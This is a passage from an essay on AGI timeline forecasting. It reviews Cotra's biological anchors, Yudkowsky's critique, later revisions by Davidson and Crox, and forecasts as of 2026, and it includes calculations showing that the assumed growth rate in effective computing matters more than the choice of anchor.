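The genome anchor, the oddest of the anchors, is based on the idea that evolution searched for a compact set of instructions that grows into a brain, and that engineers might do something similar. But Astral Codex Ten notes that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that much of our genome has nothing to do with intelligence.

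To turn an amount of computing into a date, Cotra compared its cost with what somebody might pay for it. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, roughly a hundred times annual world output. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of national output. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

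### Yudkowsky's objection

In the essay, Yudkowsky calls eventual AGI a rare predictable fact about the future, because people keep working on the problem and making progress, and brains show that it has a solution. He denies that the brain helps anyone predict when AGI will arrive. He notes that people who expected nuclear weapons and aeroplanes were right but had no way of knowing that these would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

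His main reason is that brains and machines use their resources differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks dating AGI by comparing computing power is just as bad. It looks more sensible only because we know how differently brains and chips use energy but not how differently they use computing power.

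He also points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person does in half a second has to take fewer than about a hundred steps in a row, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in a row in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't true in general, so a well-designed machine might need much less computing than a brain.

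On this view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Yudkowsky compares forecasters who rely on that graph to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he predicts they will do so when ships are as big as the Moon. He has a working natural example and a real trend in the size of ships, but he has picked the wrong key variable.

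The 20-watt argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that matching a brain in some quantity is enough to produce a mind. It is weaker against Cotra, because there was independent evidence that computing was the key variable, and nobody had such evidence for watts. Researchers had found that the same kind of network improves in a fairly regular way when they make it larger and train it for longer. Extra electricity helps only if it powers extra computing. The anchor still has to come from biology, but the reason for choosing computing comes from these results on networks.

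Yudkowsky's best point is that an estimate based on today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low, because knowledge accumulates and the computing needed to build a mind with the best known method can only fall. Cotra did include a rate of improvement, but as a simple multiplier. Yudkowsky argues that if this were right, someone with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing. He finds this absurd because nobody in 2006 could have trained such a network at any plausible price. A multiplier that works for making an existing system more efficient may be far too small for doing something new.

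He also quotes a law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away, which should make people suspicious, though it isn't an argument against her calculation. Moravec's earlier forecast of 22 years fits the law less well.

### What the anchors can bound

Defenders of the method reply that the anchors are meant to give a range, not a specific year. They argue that anyone who rejects the evolution anchor as an upper limit has to explain why engineers would need more computing than evolution used, since the differences between engineers and evolution mostly suggest that they would need less.

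The reply works, but it doesn't narrow the date much. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. If the computing used in the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, covering that gap takes 43 years. If it grows by a factor of ten, it takes 17. The width of the range in years depends on a trend in the computer industry, so a forecaster can't work it out from biology alone.

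The lower end isn't a firm limit either, because a machine that uses computing better than a brain might need less than a lifetime's worth. The upper end assumes that luck did not help evolution. The anchors are therefore soft bounds, useful mostly for countering people who are sure that AGI will come within a year or two or that it is centuries away.

### How the forecast fared

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing, and with roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. But he thinks her original median is about twenty years too late, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median up to 2040.

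Davidson had meanwhile built a new version of the model that accounts for AI speeding up AI research. In a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, he estimated that a system able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing as one able to do 20% of them. Effective computing means the FLOP used in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In his model, AI crosses that gap in about three years. According to Alexander, the change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

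In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions in Davidson's model against data collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for AGI.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that in 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 1/44 of the original computing, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a task as broad as human-level intelligence. Researchers later found that apparent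 progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. This partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint about treating progress as a single multiplier.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed to the same weakness, mainly in passing, in an argument about the price of computing.

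Faster growth explains only part of the move to 2030. With that change alone, Crox's version of the model gave late 2034. He also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, which cuts the computing that full automation requires by nearly four orders of magnitude. The 2.5% figure was a judgment supported by a few tests, so the 2030 date depends partly on a guess about current systems.

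It is also too early to say that the corrected model is right. Alexander's evidence is that its answer agrees with what informed people now expect, but those people have been watching the same trends. A median forecast of 2052 can't be proved wrong in 2026, though one of the inputs clearly was wrong.

### The growth rate matters more than the anchor

Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ FLOP, so this would put the requirement at around 10³⁵. If effective computing grows by a factor g each year, the time to cross a gap of k orders of magnitude is

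years = k ÷ log₁₀(g)

For g = 3.6 the logarithm is 0.556, and for g = 10.7 it is 1.029.

| Growth per year | Time to cross 12 orders | Extra time if the anchor is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 1.9 years |

Counting from 2020, the lower two rows give about 2042 and 2032. A 100-fold error in the estimate for the brain would therefore have made the forecast wrong by a few years, while using 3.6 instead of 10.7 would have made it wrong by ten years.

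The top row is there because 3.6 may be slightly off as the figure for Cotra's assumption. Alexander's review also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computing before any allowance for algorithms, so one of the two may be a mistake. The rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 combine to growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate the twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which is close to her median of 2052 and makes the effect of the growth rate larger.

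This also explains a result that had puzzled Alexander in 2022. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they came from quantities as different as the genome and the length of a training task. All of them used the same growth rates, and when computing grows fast, large differences in the amount required change the date relatively little. The agreement therefore came mostly from this shared assumption rather than from several methods independently confirming one another.

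Alexander had tried changing the assumptions himself, giving the anchors different weights, lowering spending and economic growth, and making algorithms improve faster and prices fall more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. However, a sensitivity test shows only the effects of the values tried, and his faster setting for algorithms halved the requirement every year and a half, whereas growth of 200% a year halves it about every eight months. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly criticised the report for using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges.

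The formula assumes steady growth, which can't last. If spending on the largest training run doubled every year from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass $1 trillion in 2035. Growth will probably slow before then unless AI earns enough to pay for it. A forecast of 2032 depends on fast growth lasting until then. If the right anchor is a few orders of magnitude higher, AGI may arrive much later than the date in the table.

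### A lifetime of brain computing

The lifetime anchor is the closest thing in AI to Kokotajlo's bar for bird muscle. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, does

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

In Kokotajlo's essay, an imaginary optimist predicts that once engineers can train a network as big as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime, they will need only a few years to work out the details. Engineers can now do that much training. Google's PaLM probably passed one lifetime of computation in 2022. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about twenty lifetimes.

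In 2022, Alexander wrote that if human-level AI were that easy, OpenAI should have reached it by accident while building a prototype of GPT-4. OpenAI did not reach it with GPT-4, which could pass many professional exams and write short programs but couldn't do most jobs and made mistakes that no competent person would make.

The simplest version of the analogy, in which AGI arrives as soon as a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, is wrong. The version with a few years' delay is harder to judge, partly because nobody knows exactly when training runs passed that threshold. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs passed the bottom of that range before 2020 and the top only in 2025. If engines were good enough for flight when Hiram Maxim tested his machine in the early 1890s, controlled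 flight took about ten more years. If AI passed the threshold in 2023, a similar delay would mean AGI by about 2033.

Progress since 2023 somewhat supports the analogy. AI systems have gone from writing short programs to completing software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and their training runs used a tiny fraction of the 10³³ FLOP in Cotra's middle anchors. Even after multiplying by five years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year, the largest runs of 2025 come to only about 10²⁹ FLOP. If the computation a brain does in a lifetime were irrelevant to what machines need, there would be no particular reason for so much ability to appear within a few orders of magnitude of it.

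The case against the analogy is that nothing special seems to have happened when language models passed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. An aeroplane becomes able to take off quite suddenly as engine power increases, but language models improved fairly smoothly before and after the threshold, and nobody could have located it from their test scores alone.

Neural networks are still smaller than the brain. If one parameter counts as one synapse, the largest network was about a thousandth of the brain's size when Kokotajlo wrote his essay in 2021. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, but Meta reported 405 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so Kimi K2 is still 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

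A model so much smaller than a brain can use more computing in training because it sees far more examples. Training a network takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token of text. For Llama 3.1, with about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about 36 lifetimes. The brain spreads its computing over many more connections and much less text. Machines have therefore matched the total by a different route, and since Kokotajlo's optimist asked for a network of the brain's size as well, his condition hasn't yet been met in full.

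It is unclear whether AGI requires a network as large as the brain. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, so a brain-sized one might close some of the gap in data efficiency. But a parameter may not be equivalent to a synapse. If one parameter can replace a hundred synapses, today's largest networks are already big enough or nearly so. If it can replace only one, reaching the brain's size may take another decade.

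### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, updates its forecasts several times a year. In the spring of 2026 his median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as AI so useful that a company building AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. An automated coder would be well short of AGI, but the project expects it to speed up AGI research. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, though at the end of 2025 Lifland had given a 10% chance that the milestone would come after 2085.

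Other forecasters have moved the same way. In 2022 the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2052, the same as Cotra's. By July 2026 the site's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. A 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave later dates, with a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 of machines that could take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests many of the researchers had not thought hard about either answer.

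Newer models mostly leave out the brain. Davidson still took his training requirement from Cotra's anchors, but Crox replaced it with an estimate based on what the systems of 2024 could do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in skilled human time, that AI completes half the time. The AI Futures Project extrapolates that length and ties it to effective computing, much as Cotra did.

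This is an improvement, because the measurements come from the machines whose progress the forecasters want to predict. But someone still has to decide how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a programmer, which is another version of the anchor problem. METR's longest reliable measurements stop at about 16 hours. Alexander reports that the project guessed AI would start seriously improving itself once it could manage tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. If the task length doubles every four months, it will go from 16 hours to a 40-hour week in about five months, and to three months of full-time work in about twenty.
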